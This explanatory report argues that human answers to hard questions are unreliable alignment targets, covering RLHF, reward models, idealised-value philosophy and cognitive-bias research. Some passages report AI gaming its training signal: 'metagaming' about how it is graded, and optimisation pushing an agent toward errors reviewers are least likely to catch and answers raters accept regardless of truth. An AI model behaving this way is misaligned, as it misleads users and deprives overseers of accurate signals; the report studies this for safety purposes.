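# Why Human Answers to Hard Questions Are Unreliable Targets for AI Alignment

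## How AI systems are trained on people's answers

AI alignment is the task of making artificial intelligence systems reliably do what people want. What people want is too intricate to write down as rules, so developers have mostly relied on asking them. People judge which of a system's outputs are good, true or preferable, and developers adjust the system to produce more of the kind people approved of. This works as long as people can tell a good answer from a bad one, but often they cannot. In this report, a question is hard if the people asked cannot be counted on to give, or even recognise, the right answer in the time they have. Whether a surgeon was negligent is a hard question for most people, and so is which of two routes a new railway line should take.

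### Learning values by asking

Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell's *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) describes the plan behind this practice and its main weakness. Developers ask people many questions about what they want, train a model to predict the answers, and then optimise an AI system to score well according to that model. In its announcement of the paper (*AI safety needs social scientists*, 2019), OpenAI said this was how it hoped to achieve alignment.

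The questions concern particular cases, which people can often judge even when they cannot state the rule behind their judgment. A model that has seen enough of these judgments may learn the rule in the same approximate form in which people hold it. The model learns facts and values from the same answers. In Irving and Askell's example, a system that learns to make "better" statements would learn that rain falls from clouds, that rain is good for plants and that many people dislike rain. A factual mistake in people's answers therefore enters the model of human values as easily as a considered preference does.

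Irving and Askell observe that if people answered every question about their values reliably and accurately, the only remaining doubts would be about the machine learning, and more answers would mean a better model. Most of their paper is about people's failure to answer this way.

### From a comparison to a trained model

Developers usually carry out the plan with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that a learned model predicts people will rate highly. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the standard three-stage recipe to InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI built in 2022. Before these stages, a language model has learned from a very large collection of writing to continue text by predicting the next word or fragment of a word. In the first stage, developers train it on examples of questions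 with good answers, about 10,000 of them in the early recipe, so that it answers a question when it might previously have listed more questions. People begin judging the model's replies in the second stage.

In an invented example, someone asks which of two 10,000-euro loans costs less overall, one at 5 per cent over five years or one at 4 per cent over ten, both with equal monthly repayments. The model generates two replies. Reply A is that the five-year loan costs less because interest runs for half as long. Reply B is that the ten-year loan costs less because its rate is lower. Reply A is right, because the interest comes to about 1,320 euros over five years and about 2,150 over ten. But a rater with only a minute and no calculator may well find B more convincing. Suppose 70 out of 100 raters prefer B.

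Each of them has made a pairwise comparison. Some interfaces let raters grade the strength of a preference on a scale of eight points, though, as Lambert notes, developers commonly reduce this to a winner and a loser before training. The comparisons go to a reward model, a second model that learns to predict human ratings. It is usually a copy of the language model with an added final layer that outputs a single number, the score r. The Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952, ties the scores to the choices:

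P(B preferred to A) = exp(r(B)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(r(A) − r(B))]

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the probability rises towards 1 as B's lead grows. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same amount to both does not change it. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −log P(chosen reply preferred to rejected reply). For the loan question alone, the best fit gives B a probability of 0.7, which corresponds to a lead of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. A real reward model fits many comparisons at once (InstructGPT's drew on 33,000 prompts) and then scores replies that no person has seen.

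In the third stage the language model generates replies to further prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes the high-scoring replies more probable. Developers also subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The penalty is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, multiplied by a constant β. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives the ideal solution in closed form:

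new probability of a reply ∝ starting probability × exp(r / β)

Suppose the model recommended the right loan 60 per cent of the time before this stage, and that A's score is zero. With β = 1, the weight of reply B becomes 0.4 × 2.33, or 0.93, against 0.6 for reply A, and the model now recommends the wrong loan in 61 per cent of its replies. With β = 0.25, which puts stronger optimisation pressure on the model, the figure is 95 per cent, so the model errs more often than its raters did. Its share of correct recommendations has then fallen from 60 per cent to 5 per cent, even though every stage worked as designed. Actual training only approximates this solution.

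### The target and the training signal

The developers in the example wanted the reply that names the cheaper loan. That was their target, the behaviour that training should produce. But they had only a training signal, which is the ratings, comparisons or labels from which a system learns what to do more or less of. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes the learned reward as a surrogate for the true reward, on the tacit assumption that both lead to the same best behaviour. That assumption fails in the loan example, and nothing inside the procedure reveals the failure. The Bradley-Terry formula allows for an unreliable judge, as the survey points out, but it treats each choice as a noisy measurement of a reply's underlying strength. It therefore treats the choices of the 30 raters who were correct as noise.

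Comparisons also provide less information about correctness than they seem to. Lambert stresses that the chosen answer is often just better than the alternatives (clearer, safer or less incorrect), and that every answer in a comparison may be wrong.

For questions of value, Irving and Askell define the target as the answer a person would give with their biases corrected, all relevant knowledge and enough time to think. They set aside what is good in an objective and universal sense because, whatever its philosophical standing, nobody can yet train a system towards it. But no rater can supply the reflective answer on request either.

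RLHF asks raters to judge answers rather than write them, and much of the confidence in the method comes from this. According to Lambert, one of the field's core intuitions is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. Leike (2024) relied on the same idea in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a talk about experiments at OpenAI. Leike described supervision as a series of yes-or-no judgments made without access to the truth, such as whether a statement is correct or whether an AI agent harmed someone during a long run of actions. Leike thought in 2024 that paid raters could still usually tell whether a chatbot's reply was good, but that this would not last.

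How much easier it is to judge an answer than to produce one depends on the question. Anyone who reads the clues can spot mistakes in a completed crossword. But to judge the loan replies properly, a rater has to do the same calculation that would have produced the answer. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's safety plan, expect supervision to get harder as a system's abilities further exceed its overseer's. They do not propose to rely on human overseers alone for sufficiently powerful systems.

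### Where people's answers enter training in 2026

RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. In mathematics and programming, developers can often replace the rater with an automatic check of the result. In other areas they still use people's judgments, some of them directly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the use of crowd workers for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists sources that include people's interactions with products such as ChatGPT, subject to their privacy settings, and examples of office work that OpenAI created with experienced professionals. For the earlier GPT-5.6, OpenAI also mentioned material from human trainers and researchers. According to Lambert, it is not publicly known how much of the latest models' preference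 data comes from people and how much comes from other AI models.

Lambert estimates that a single human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten, while one from an AI rater costs less than a cent. People still have to decide what the AI rater should prefer. Anthropic does this with a constitution, a written statement of the values it wants its Claude models to have. In the original method, Constitutional AI, a model criticises and rewrites its own replies using a written principle. A model then compares pairs of replies using such a principle, and the rest of the RLHF procedure uses its choices in place of human ones. Anthropic reported in January 2026 that Claude now uses the constitution to write training conversations and rank possible responses.

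OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the company trains its reasoning models by reinforcement learning and wants them to follow written policies. The company also monitors for what it calls metagaming, in which a model reasons in writing about how it will be graded, rewarded or monitored. A model that does this treats the training signal as separate from the task.

Developers also use rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a single prompt. A model grades each reply against them. Lambert reproduces a rubric for a prompt from a museum curator who wants five obscure artefacts for an exhibition on ancient mysteries. Some of its ten criteria are easy to check, such as whether the reply includes exactly five artefacts. Others call for taste, such as whether the language stimulates curiosity. Only one criterion covers accuracy, together with clarity and good organisation, and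 the grading model has to decide whether a reply meets it.

As a rule of thumb, Lambert describes human preference data as noisy but low in bias, and AI preference data as less noisy but more biased. That may be fair if the aim is to learn what people like. But in the same book, Lambert warns of regular distortions in human ratings, including a preference for long replies and for replies that agree with the user, and these are biases if the aim is to find the right answer.

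### Why people do not answer reliably

Irving and Askell give four reasons why direct answers go wrong. The first is that people have cognitive biases, which move their judgment away from the right answer in a predictable direction, and ethical biases, such as favouring their own group. They expect direct answers to come mainly from fast, heuristic thinking, whereas a developer would want the answers to reflect slow deliberation too. According to OpenAI's announcement of the paper, for example, including the word "morally" in a question can change how wrong people judge an action to be.

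People may also lack domain knowledge. Deciding whether an injury amounts to medical malpractice can require detailed knowledge of both medicine and law. A rater who has neither can still choose between two opinions on the case, and that choice counts in training like any other. Some questions require expertise in more fields than any one person has mastered. Irving and Askell say that advanced AI may also raise questions that need deeper expertise than any human has.

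Limited cognitive capacity is a separate obstacle, because a person who knows everything relevant may still be unable to work out the answer. Every chess player knows the rules, but nobody can work through enough continuations to be sure of the best move, and programs surpassed the strongest humans long ago. Irving and Askell give the practical example of a request to "design the best transit system". Even a planner with complete maps, budgets and passenger counts could compare only a tiny fraction of the possible networks.

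The last reason is that correctness may depend on a community. In a trust game, an investor hands money to a trustee, who decides how much to give back. Returning at least half may be correct in one community but not in another. A researcher could find a community's standard by asking earlier players how much a trustee *should* return, but not by asking how much most trustees do return. If a developer asks the wrong people or words the question badly, the mistake is the developer's and not a flaw in the respondents' judgment, so this reason has more to do with the design of the questions than with human limits.

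Irving and Askell maintain that a right answer exists, even though a person in any of these situations may be unable to give it. They also warn that a capable system that learns from such a person may produce answers that sound plausible but are subtly wrong. This could happen without any intention to deceive, since a system trained on human data might have no notion of truth apart from what people say is best.

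### The argument in five premises

The case against using human answers to hard questions as a target for alignment runs as follows.

1. Hard questions have right answers. Irving and Askell identify the right answer with the reflective answer.
2. People often miss these answers, because of biases, missing expertise or too little time and capacity to work them out.
3. The misses are systematic: they point the same way across judgments and remain however many judgments one averages. Random errors differ from one judgment to the next and cancel out. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* draws the same line between noise, which a procedure can see through by sampling enough, and systematic error, which it has to withstand in some other way.
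4. Training enlarges the misses. According to *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), optimisation pressure concentrates an AI agent's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.
5. The available repairs do not fully remove them. The leading candidates are scalable oversight, meaning methods that should let people supervise systems on tasks they cannot judge unaided, and generalisation, in which developers train on tasks that people can judge and hope that the good behaviour carries over. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* finds new difficulties for both when the task is alignment research itself.

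If all five hold, a system trained hard enough on people's answers to hard questions will learn to give answers that people accept, whether or not those answers are right, and neither more raters nor more training will fix this.

If the first premise were false, there would be no right answer for people to miss, which some would say is the case for moral questions. If the third were false, developers could fix the problem by hiring more raters. Had each rater of the loan replies judged independently, with even a 51 per cent chance of being right, the majority of a large enough group would have picked reply A. The fourth premise determines how much a small bias matters, since a slight bias among raters does little harm if training only reproduces it. New methods are most likely to overturn the fifth premise, but its claim is modest because it would still be true if a method removed nine errors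 in ten.

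## What makes a human answer wrong

The first of the five premises is that hard questions have right answers. Anyone who calls an answer biased, ignorant or hasty assumes that a better one existed. Nobody doubts this premise for some questions, such as those in arithmetic, but philosophers have disputed it for decades for others, such as those in ethics. The dispute affects how much of the case against human answers applies to ethics as well as arithmetic.

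### Facts, values and mixtures of the two

Facts about the world determine the right answer to a factual question. The five-year loan costs less overall, and it would still cost less if all 100 raters had picked the other loan. People may be unable to find the right answer, even if they all work together, but there still is one.

Questions of value are about what is good, fair or worth wanting. The same borrower would pay about 189 euros a month on the five-year loan and about 101 on the ten-year loan, but the five-year loan would save some 830 euros in interest. Arithmetic cannot settle whether that saving is worth the tighter monthly budget. The answer depends at least partly on what the borrower cares about, and it is much less clear what would make it wrong.

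Many questions involve both facts and values. Irving and Askell use medical malpractice as an example of missing knowledge, but the question is also partly about values. Suppose a surgeon sends a patient home without a scan, and the patient is injured by a bleed that the scan would have shown. Whether the surgeon was negligent depends partly on how often such patients bleed and whether a scan would have caught the bleed in time, which are factual questions. It also depends on a value judgment about how large a risk a surgeon may leave unchecked when scans cost money and other patients need the machine.

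Factual mistakes and differences in values can produce the same answer. Suppose a surgeon did not order a scan when the true risk of a bleed was 1 in 200. One rater believes the risk was 1 in 2,000 and thinks surgeons must scan whenever it exceeds 1 in 1,000. Another knows the true risk but would require a scan only above 1 in 100. Both answer "not negligent". The first rater has made a factual mistake and would give the opposite verdict with the right number. The second is wrong only if a threshold of 1 in 100 is too lax. Because both give the same label, a model cannot learn from it which threshold people hold. In a later case with a known risk of 1 in 500, the two raters would disagree.

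A developer cannot easily avoid this problem by teaching a model the facts first and the values afterwards. Irving and Askell doubt that anyone can cleanly separate the two inside a learned model. A rule that mentions gender, for instance, works only if the system recognises gender correctly. They cite Buolamwini and Gebru's finding that commercial classifiers with a 1 per cent error rate on white men failed to recognise black women up to 34 per cent of the time. A system that relied on such a classifier could misapply a fair rule to black women more often than to white men.

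### The reflective answer and its ancestors

Irving and Askell define the right answer to all of these questions as the reflective answer. In the extreme case, the person has no biases, has all the knowledge in the world, and can think for an arbitrarily long time, and alignment could mean "the answer they give then, after these limitations have been removed". Methods that split a hard question into checkable steps try to approximate this answer.

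Under this definition, the reflective answer plays a different role for facts than for values. In the loan question, one loan is in fact cheaper, and a person with all the knowledge in the world would identify it, so the reflective answer is just a very reliable guide to the truth. On a question of value, there may be no further truth for reflection to find, in which case the reflective answer is itself the standard of correctness. Most of the philosophical objections to the definition concern this second case.

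Irving and Askell call the end state reflective equilibrium. Nelson Goodman described the underlying process in 1955, for rules of reasoning: people amend a rule if it yields an inference they are unwilling to accept, and reject an inference if it breaks a rule they are unwilling to amend. John Rawls named the idea in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and applied it to morality, where a person adjusts general principles and judgments about particular cases until they fit. Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values* describes someone whose beliefs don't fit. This person believes that letting a child drown to save an expensive suit is wrong, that buying the suit instead of donating the money to save a distant child is permissible, and that no morally relevant difference separates the two cases. The person must give up one of these beliefs, but requiring them to fit does not determine which.

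Rawls's adjustments can proceed without any new facts, but Irving and Askell's definition emphasizes complete knowledge, which makes it closer to what philosophers call full-information accounts of a person's good. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, traces these accounts to John Stuart Mill's test of asking people who know both options which one they prefer. Richard Brandt (1979) gives authority to the desires that survive repeated and vivid exposure to the relevant facts. Peter Railton (1986) identifies a person's good with what a fully informed and error-free version of that person would want the *actual* person to want. Luke Muehlhauser and the pseudonymous crazy88 (2013) explain why such a definition doesn't simply use the informed version's own desires. Someone who wants to see a film should look up the session times, but a fully informed version of that person already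 knows them and has no wish to look. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith gives a related account of reasons for action, on which people have reason to do what they would want themselves to do if they were fully rational, and fully rational people would converge on the same desires.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, turned this line of thought into a proposal for what a very powerful AI system should do. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) starts with a man called Fred, who asks for box A because he believes it holds a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so giving him box A would fulfil his request without giving him what he wants. Yudkowsky calls Fred's deeper wish for the diamond his volition. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) extends the idea to humankind. It is what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they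 wish to be and had developed further together, so far as their wishes agree.

Yudkowsky also proposed three rough measures of how far to trust such an extrapolation. Spread is how unpredictable the result is, muddle is how much it contradicts itself, and distance is how hard it would be to explain to the person as they are now. In Fred's case the distance is short, because he would accept box B as soon as he heard where the diamond is. At long distances, the present person would find the result incomprehensible, and Yudkowsky would be far more willing to let such a distant self veto an action than command one.

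These theories have a practical appeal for someone designing an AI system. In a comment on the essay by Muehlhauser and crazy88, Yudkowsky compared the task to writing a chess program. A programmer can't use an instruction to make "good moves", but can approximate a precise definition of winning. Adding true beliefs to a model of a person's decisions and running the model for longer at least sounds like a computation.

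### Whether there is a rational self to recover

All of this assumes that removing a person's limitations would uncover an answer. The economist Robert Sugden rejects this assumption, and Irving and Askell themselves quote his claim that a human being is not a rational entity inside an "error-prone psychological shell". *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) criticizes economists on the same grounds for treating inconsistent choices as mistakes and trying to reconstruct the preferences people would have acted on if they had reasoned correctly.

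In an experiment by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money. Others were given the mug first and then decided at what price they would sell it back. Both groups could leave with the same things, a mug or money, but the median valuation was $3.12 among the choosers and $7.12 among the sellers. Being told that one owns a mug seems a poor reason to value it at more than twice as much, but the experiment does not show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low. If the way of asking partly created the valuations, the students may have had no earlier preference to misreport.

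Infante and colleagues then test the assumption with a thought experiment. Joe, an ordinary man, takes whichever of cream cake and fruit the cafeteria displays more prominently. If he had unlimited intelligence, memory, attention and self-control, and knew every published fact, he would know exactly what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. But this knowledge need not determine how he should weigh health against enjoyment. If it doesn't, he would still feel drawn to the more prominent dish, and he could take it without breaking any principle of sound reasoning. If rationality required a fixed preference, the improved Joe would have to make one up, and it is hard to see why that preference should count as what the ordinary Joe wanted all along.

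Defenders of the approach reply that they don't need to assume an inner agent. If a woman cares about her health, goes on sugar binges and regrets each one, they argue, her concern and regret are enough to call the binges mistakes, whatever causes them. This reply is convincing when a person's other attitudes all favor the same choice. It helps little with the mug example, because consistency requires only that the two valuations match, and any figure would satisfy that.

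Infante and colleagues accept that it may be reasonable to call some choices mistakes, as when energy companies sell an identical product under complicated tariffs and customers often fail to pick the cheapest. The loan question is similar. They also describe Bernheim and Rangel's proposal to rely on choices that stay the same when irrelevant circumstances change, and to accept whatever ambiguity remains. A similar approach would be sensible for human ratings. A preference is some evidence of what a person wants if it survives rewording, but may be very little evidence if it flips.

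### Whether the informed self can speak for the actual one

Even if reflection yields an answer, the person who gives it may by then be very different. Sobel, who later defended idealisation, raised several objections to it in 1994, which Muehlhauser and crazy88 set out. A person's outlook changes over the years, so there are many informed selves, and they may give conflicting advice. Perhaps some lives can be judged only from the inside, and living one may make a person less able to judge another. For example, Sobel says, nobody can try all their possible first kisses, because only one can be the first. An adviser could try to live each life in turn, forgetting each before the next, and recover all the memories at the end. But the experience might drive the adviser mad, or the adviser might see the original person's limited existence as a healthy person sees severe brain damage, and conclude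 that the original would be better off dead.

In response, Muehlhauser and crazy88 propose replacing the single adviser who lives every life with a parliament of many simulated versions of the person, developed from different starting times and along different paths. The members vote and trade with one another to reach a verdict, and none of them needs amnesia. However, no member can compare all the lives, and Muehlhauser and crazy88 admit that the parliament may still look down on the original person.

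Connie Rosati's 1995 objections concern the adviser's authority. According to a review by Norlin (1995), Rosati argues that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. To grasp how a tactless person hurts friends, an adviser needs empathy that the tactless person may lack. The adviser's wishes may then not matter to that person, much as someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order it because an imaginary chocolate-loving self would. Rosati also doubts that the idea of such an adviser is coherent. Someone who could appreciate both a sympathetic life and an obtuse one from within would have to be so changeable that they had no settled character from which to prefer either.

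Norlin replies that these objections apply only if full information means everything there is to know, not everything the person is capable of knowing. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, also replies to Rosati, by counting people's ideals about what kind of person to be among their present motives, so an adviser who starts from those motives takes the ideals into account.

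Norlin's restriction seems right for most questions that raters face. A rater with the correct figures, a patient expert to consult and a free week is recognisably the same person, and this help is enough to expose the mistake about the surgeon's scan. But Irving and Askell's definition specifies the extreme version, and once we retreat from it there is no obvious place to stop. Carlsmith considers defining a person's values by what ten copies of that person would conclude after a thousand years, then asks why it shouldn't be a hundred copies, or a billion years.

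### Why idealise, and in what order

David Enoch's *Why Idealize?* (2005) questions why people's desires need any correction before we trust them. Its central analogy, as Sobel recounts it, is a watch. People who want to know the time have good reason to keep their watch's battery charged, because the time does not depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be right and a flat battery would not matter. Correcting desires therefore looks like maintaining an instrument, which makes sense only if desires detect some good that exists independently of them. But in that case desires do not make anything good, however well informed they are.

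Sobel replies with the example of a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The tester cleanses the taster's palate between flavours, varies the order and makes sure the taster is about equally hungry each time. These steps give the taster an accurate impression of each flavour without presupposing a correct favourite. Someone who forms a desire without an accurate impression wants the thing as they falsely imagine it. Enoch was not persuaded and answered in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

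Sobel's reply justifies giving people more information, but it does much less to justify removing their biases, which Irving and Askell's definition also requires. Carlsmith asks what counts as a bias about values if there is no independent truth about them, and why calm judgments should be better than heated ones. Irving and Askell list favouring one's own group as an ethical bias, yet many people would still put their own children first after any amount of thought. Calling one kind of favouritism a bias and another a value is a moral judgment, and the developer who writes the instructions for raters has to make it.

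The order in which people consider things may also affect where their reflection ends. In experiments, order already affects people's judgments of moral cases. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would do the same to them, and it is unclear whether full reflection includes reading it. The altruist sees the book as brainwashing now but would see it as a revelation after reading it. They could decide using their present attitudes, but those may conflict with one another, and nothing could then correct them. Using the attitudes they would have after reflection is circular, since any sufficiently thorough brainwashing would leave its victim approving of the process.

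One response is to hope that most reasonable paths of reflection lead to similar conclusions, which may be true, though nobody has shown it. Carlsmith also suggests tolerating some vagueness. Few of a person's possible reflective selves would devote themselves to maximising helium or eating bricks, and their partial agreement could guide the actual person even if no single self has special authority. On this view, an answer is wrong if no acceptable course of reflection would support it, so a student who valued a mug at $700 would be mistaken even if the mug had no exact worth to them.

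### Disagreement that survives reflection

Irving and Askell expect people and cultures to still disagree at reflective equilibrium about which actions are good or bad. They would count an AI system as aligned if it recognised what it did not know and chose actions that work however the uncertainty is resolved. If no such action existed, it could refer the matter back to people or do nothing. They admit that these fallbacks fail when a driver has lost the brakes and must swerve left or right, but they think doing nothing is usually still an option for long-term safety.

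Yudkowsky treats agreement as a matter of degree. A strong, clear wish held by 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60 per cent, and preventing something should take less agreement than bringing it about. When the extrapolation becomes too chaotic, the system should call a programmer or shut itself down. Arbital's later *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* limits the system to what most existing people, once extrapolated, would predictably want in common.

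Under these proposals, an answer can be wrong even where no single answer is right. If thoughtful people would still disagree about a question after reflection, an assistant that confidently takes one side makes the question seem more settled than it is. Pairwise comparisons can easily reward this error, because raters who share the assistant's view may well prefer the confident reply, and a forced choice gives them no way to record that the disagreement would survive reflection.

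### Standards that belong to a community

The right amount to return in the trust game depends on a community's attitudes, but any one person can be wrong about it. A visitor may return a third where the custom is half, and could not discover the mistake just by thinking, because the missing information is about other people. The question becomes largely factual once it specifies a community. If it doesn't, a developer might pool answers from a community that expects half and an equally large one that expects a third. The average would be about 42 per cent, which is correct in neither community.

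A community might expect trustees to keep everything, but that would not settle whether the custom is a good one. The question "How much should the trustee return?" can be about what the custom is or whether it is good. Polling earlier players, as Irving and Askell suggest, shows only what the custom is.

### Answers that make themselves right

On a rival view, some questions have no right answer apart from what people think after due consideration. Subjectivists about well-being hold a version of this view. In Sobel's formulation, the right sort of desires *ground* what is good for the person who has them, rather than merely tracking it.

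The view fits matters of taste very well, and it fits conventions too if a community's considered attitudes replace a person's. It is plausible for many choices about one's own life, such as whether the lower monthly payment is worth 830 euros. It fails for facts, and it is less convincing where other people bear the consequences. Carlsmith accepts that it must allow for a perfectly coherent agent who maximises suffering and makes no mistake by its own standards, and many readers will take that as a reason not to base ethics on it.

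Even where the view fits, it does not make raters' actual answers right. Sobel points out that someone who has never tasted pineapple, and has no wish to, might still love it. The first premise would be entirely false only if a person's actual, uncorrected desires settled what is good for them, and Sobel reports that critics of subjectivism consider that position obviously inadequate. The premise therefore holds in full for factual questions and for the factual part of mixed ones. It holds in a weaker form for values, because reflection rules out some answers but does not always select one.

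### Gold answers

Experimenters mostly avoid these difficulties by choosing questions whose answers they already know. An experiment's gold answer, the one it treats as correct, usually comes from experts without time limits or from a mechanical check. Irving and Askell list known answers among the requirements for testing debate, a method in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge picks the winner, because without a source of truth nobody can measure whether the method worked. But developers want such methods for questions with no other source of truth, since if they had one they would train on it directly.

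Experimenters therefore hide a known answer from the judge. In one of Irving and Askell's designs, the debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog and the judge does not. In another, two experts debate a question from their field before a layperson, and whatever the field agrees on is treated as correct. Irving and Askell call this only approximate truth, but good enough. Even an agreed answer was not always available. One of their trial debates was about how fast quantum computers can solve a certain class of logic problems, which had no proven answer, so correctness depended partly on the experts' judgment.

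Experiments of this kind can measure how often people miss a fact and whether help brings them closer to it. To apply the results to values, we have to assume that whatever helps a layperson find the right answer in physics also helps with a question about fairness. It may not, because a dispute about values often turns on a point that the judge can't settle by checking a fact.

For some value-laden questions, we know part of the right answer. Bertrand and Mullainathan sent around 5,000 résumés to American employers under randomly assigned names, and whether the name sounded white or African American significantly changed the chance of a response. Irving and Askell suggest repeating the experiment with a few steps of debate before the judge decides. Nobody knows which applicants deserved a call, but most people would agree that the name should make no difference, so an experimenter can count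 the decisions that change with it. This test would miss the errors of judges who ignored the names but consistently picked the weaker candidates.

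## Cognitive biases in human judgments

Much of the psychology of judgment works like the résumé experiment: researchers change something irrelevant and see whether people's answers move.

Unlike a random mistake, a cognitive bias has a predictable direction. Suppose raters are asked which of two loans costs less overall. If one rater misreads the first loan's rate as 14 per cent instead of 4, the next may just as easily misread the second loan's rate. But if most raters choose the loan with the lower rate, anyone who knows this can predict that most will be wrong whenever that loan costs more overall.

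A taste differs from a bias because it has no right answer. Some readers like long replies, others like short ones, and both may be getting what they want. A taste for length becomes a bias when a reader wrongly judges the longer of two replies to be more accurate. Preference data is hard to interpret because a click on the longer reply looks the same in either case.

### Fast and slow thinking

Psychologists often explain biases by distinguishing two ways of reaching an answer, which *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* calls Type 1 and Type 2 thinking. Type 1 is fast and takes little effort, as when someone hears anger in a voice. Type 2 is slow and works in steps, as when someone fills in a tax return. Most judgments use some of each.

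Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974) describes how people estimate an answer when they don't have time to work it out. High-school students had five seconds to estimate a product on a blackboard. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and the other saw the same numbers in ascending order. Five seconds is enough to multiply the first few numbers from the left and guess the rest. The median estimate was 2,250 for the descending sequence and 512 for the ascending one. The correct answer is 40,320, which any of the students could probably have found with a pencil and a few minutes.

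Fast thinking relies on heuristics, rules of thumb that replace a hard question with an easier one. Tversky and Kahneman compare them to judging an object's distance by how sharp it looks. Distant objects usually look more blurred than near ones, so the rule has some validity, but people who use it overestimate distances in haze and underestimate them in clear air.

A rater who has one minute to compare two replies is in a similar position to the students. The rater can notice that one reply is longer, tidier and more confident, but can hardly check six factual claims. Irving and Askell's expectation that direct answers come mainly from fast thinking therefore seems reasonable, though it is still only an expectation. Extra time helps only if people spend it on the right steps, and some biases persist despite it.

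### Anchoring, framing and the conjunction fallacy

In the best-known experiment in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, people watched a wheel of fortune marked from 0 to 100 stop on a number. They judged whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among people whose number was 10, and 45 among those whose number was 65. Tversky and Kahneman call this anchoring, in which people start from a value and adjust it too little, even when the value is clearly arbitrary. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect. A rater who reads a figure in a model's reply before forming an estimate may well be anchored too, and that figure appears far more authoritative than a number from a wheel.

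Wording can shift preferences as strongly as an anchor shifts estimates. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to imagine a disease expected to kill 600 people and to choose between two programmes. A first group of 152 read that one programme would save 200 people for certain, while the other had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72 per cent chose the certain option. A second group of 155 read the same options described by deaths. Under one programme 400 people would die, while under the other there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22 per cent of this group chose the certain option. Tversky and Kahneman observed the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

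Training a model on the first group's answers would make it cautious, and training it on the second group's would make it gamble. The experiment does not show which policy is better for such a disease.

The question in the third experiment has a definite right answer. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) describes a fictitious woman called Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, and as a student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. Respondents were asked whether it is more probable that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second option cannot be more probable. Yet 85 per cent of respondents chose it in the two-option version, according to Charness, Karni and Levin (2010).

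Tversky and Kahneman argue that people judge how well a description fits instead of how likely it is. Linda resembles a feminist bank teller more than a bank teller. But respondents may take "bank teller" to mean one who is *not* a feminist, in which case their answer is not an error. To test this, Tversky and Kahneman showed each person only one of the two statements, along with others. Collins reports in *Debating the conjunction fallacy* that the feminist bank teller still received a mean rank of 3.3, compared with 4.4 for the bank teller, where 1 is the most probable.

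Many famous results in psychology have failed when other laboratories repeated them, so it matters whether these biases replicate. *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, the 2014 Many Labs report by Klein and colleagues, describes tests of 13 effects, including gain-loss framing and a 1995 version of anchoring, on 6,344 people in 36 samples. Framing and anchoring were among the ten that replicated consistently. The other three were two experiments on priming and one on imagined contact with other groups. *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* notes that the anchoring effect was stronger than in the original study.

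### Ethical biases and trained judges

Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumé experiment measured an ethical bias. Applicants with white-sounding names had to send about 10 résumés to get one callback, and applicants with African American-sounding names had to send about 15. The employers presumably included experienced recruiters. Their experience did not prevent the bias, perhaps because recruiters never learn how rejected applicants would have performed.

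Even philosophers, the natural experts on moral questions, seem to be swayed by the order in which they consider cases. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman had philosophers and two comparison groups judge pairs of moral cases in different orders. Some cases concerned the distinction between harming a person as a means to a good end and harming someone as a side effect. The order changed all three groups' judgments by similar amounts. It also changed which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards, so they apparently adjusted their principles to fit their judgments of the cases.

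In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman gave philosophers a version of the disease problem as well. The wording affected their answers at least as much as it affected those of other academics. Philosophers who reported expertise on the issues in question did no better, and neither did those who had to wait and were encouraged to consider other ways of describing the case. This is a problem for the idea of a reflective answer, which assumes that such reflection improves judgment. However, the study prompted very little reflection, and a philosopher who saw both wordings side by side might well correct the inconsistency.

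Statistical training does not remove the conjunction fallacy either. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* compares students with no background in statistics, graduate students who had taken at least one course, and doctoral students in decision science who had taken several advanced courses. On average, all three groups ranked the conjunction as more probable than its less likely part.

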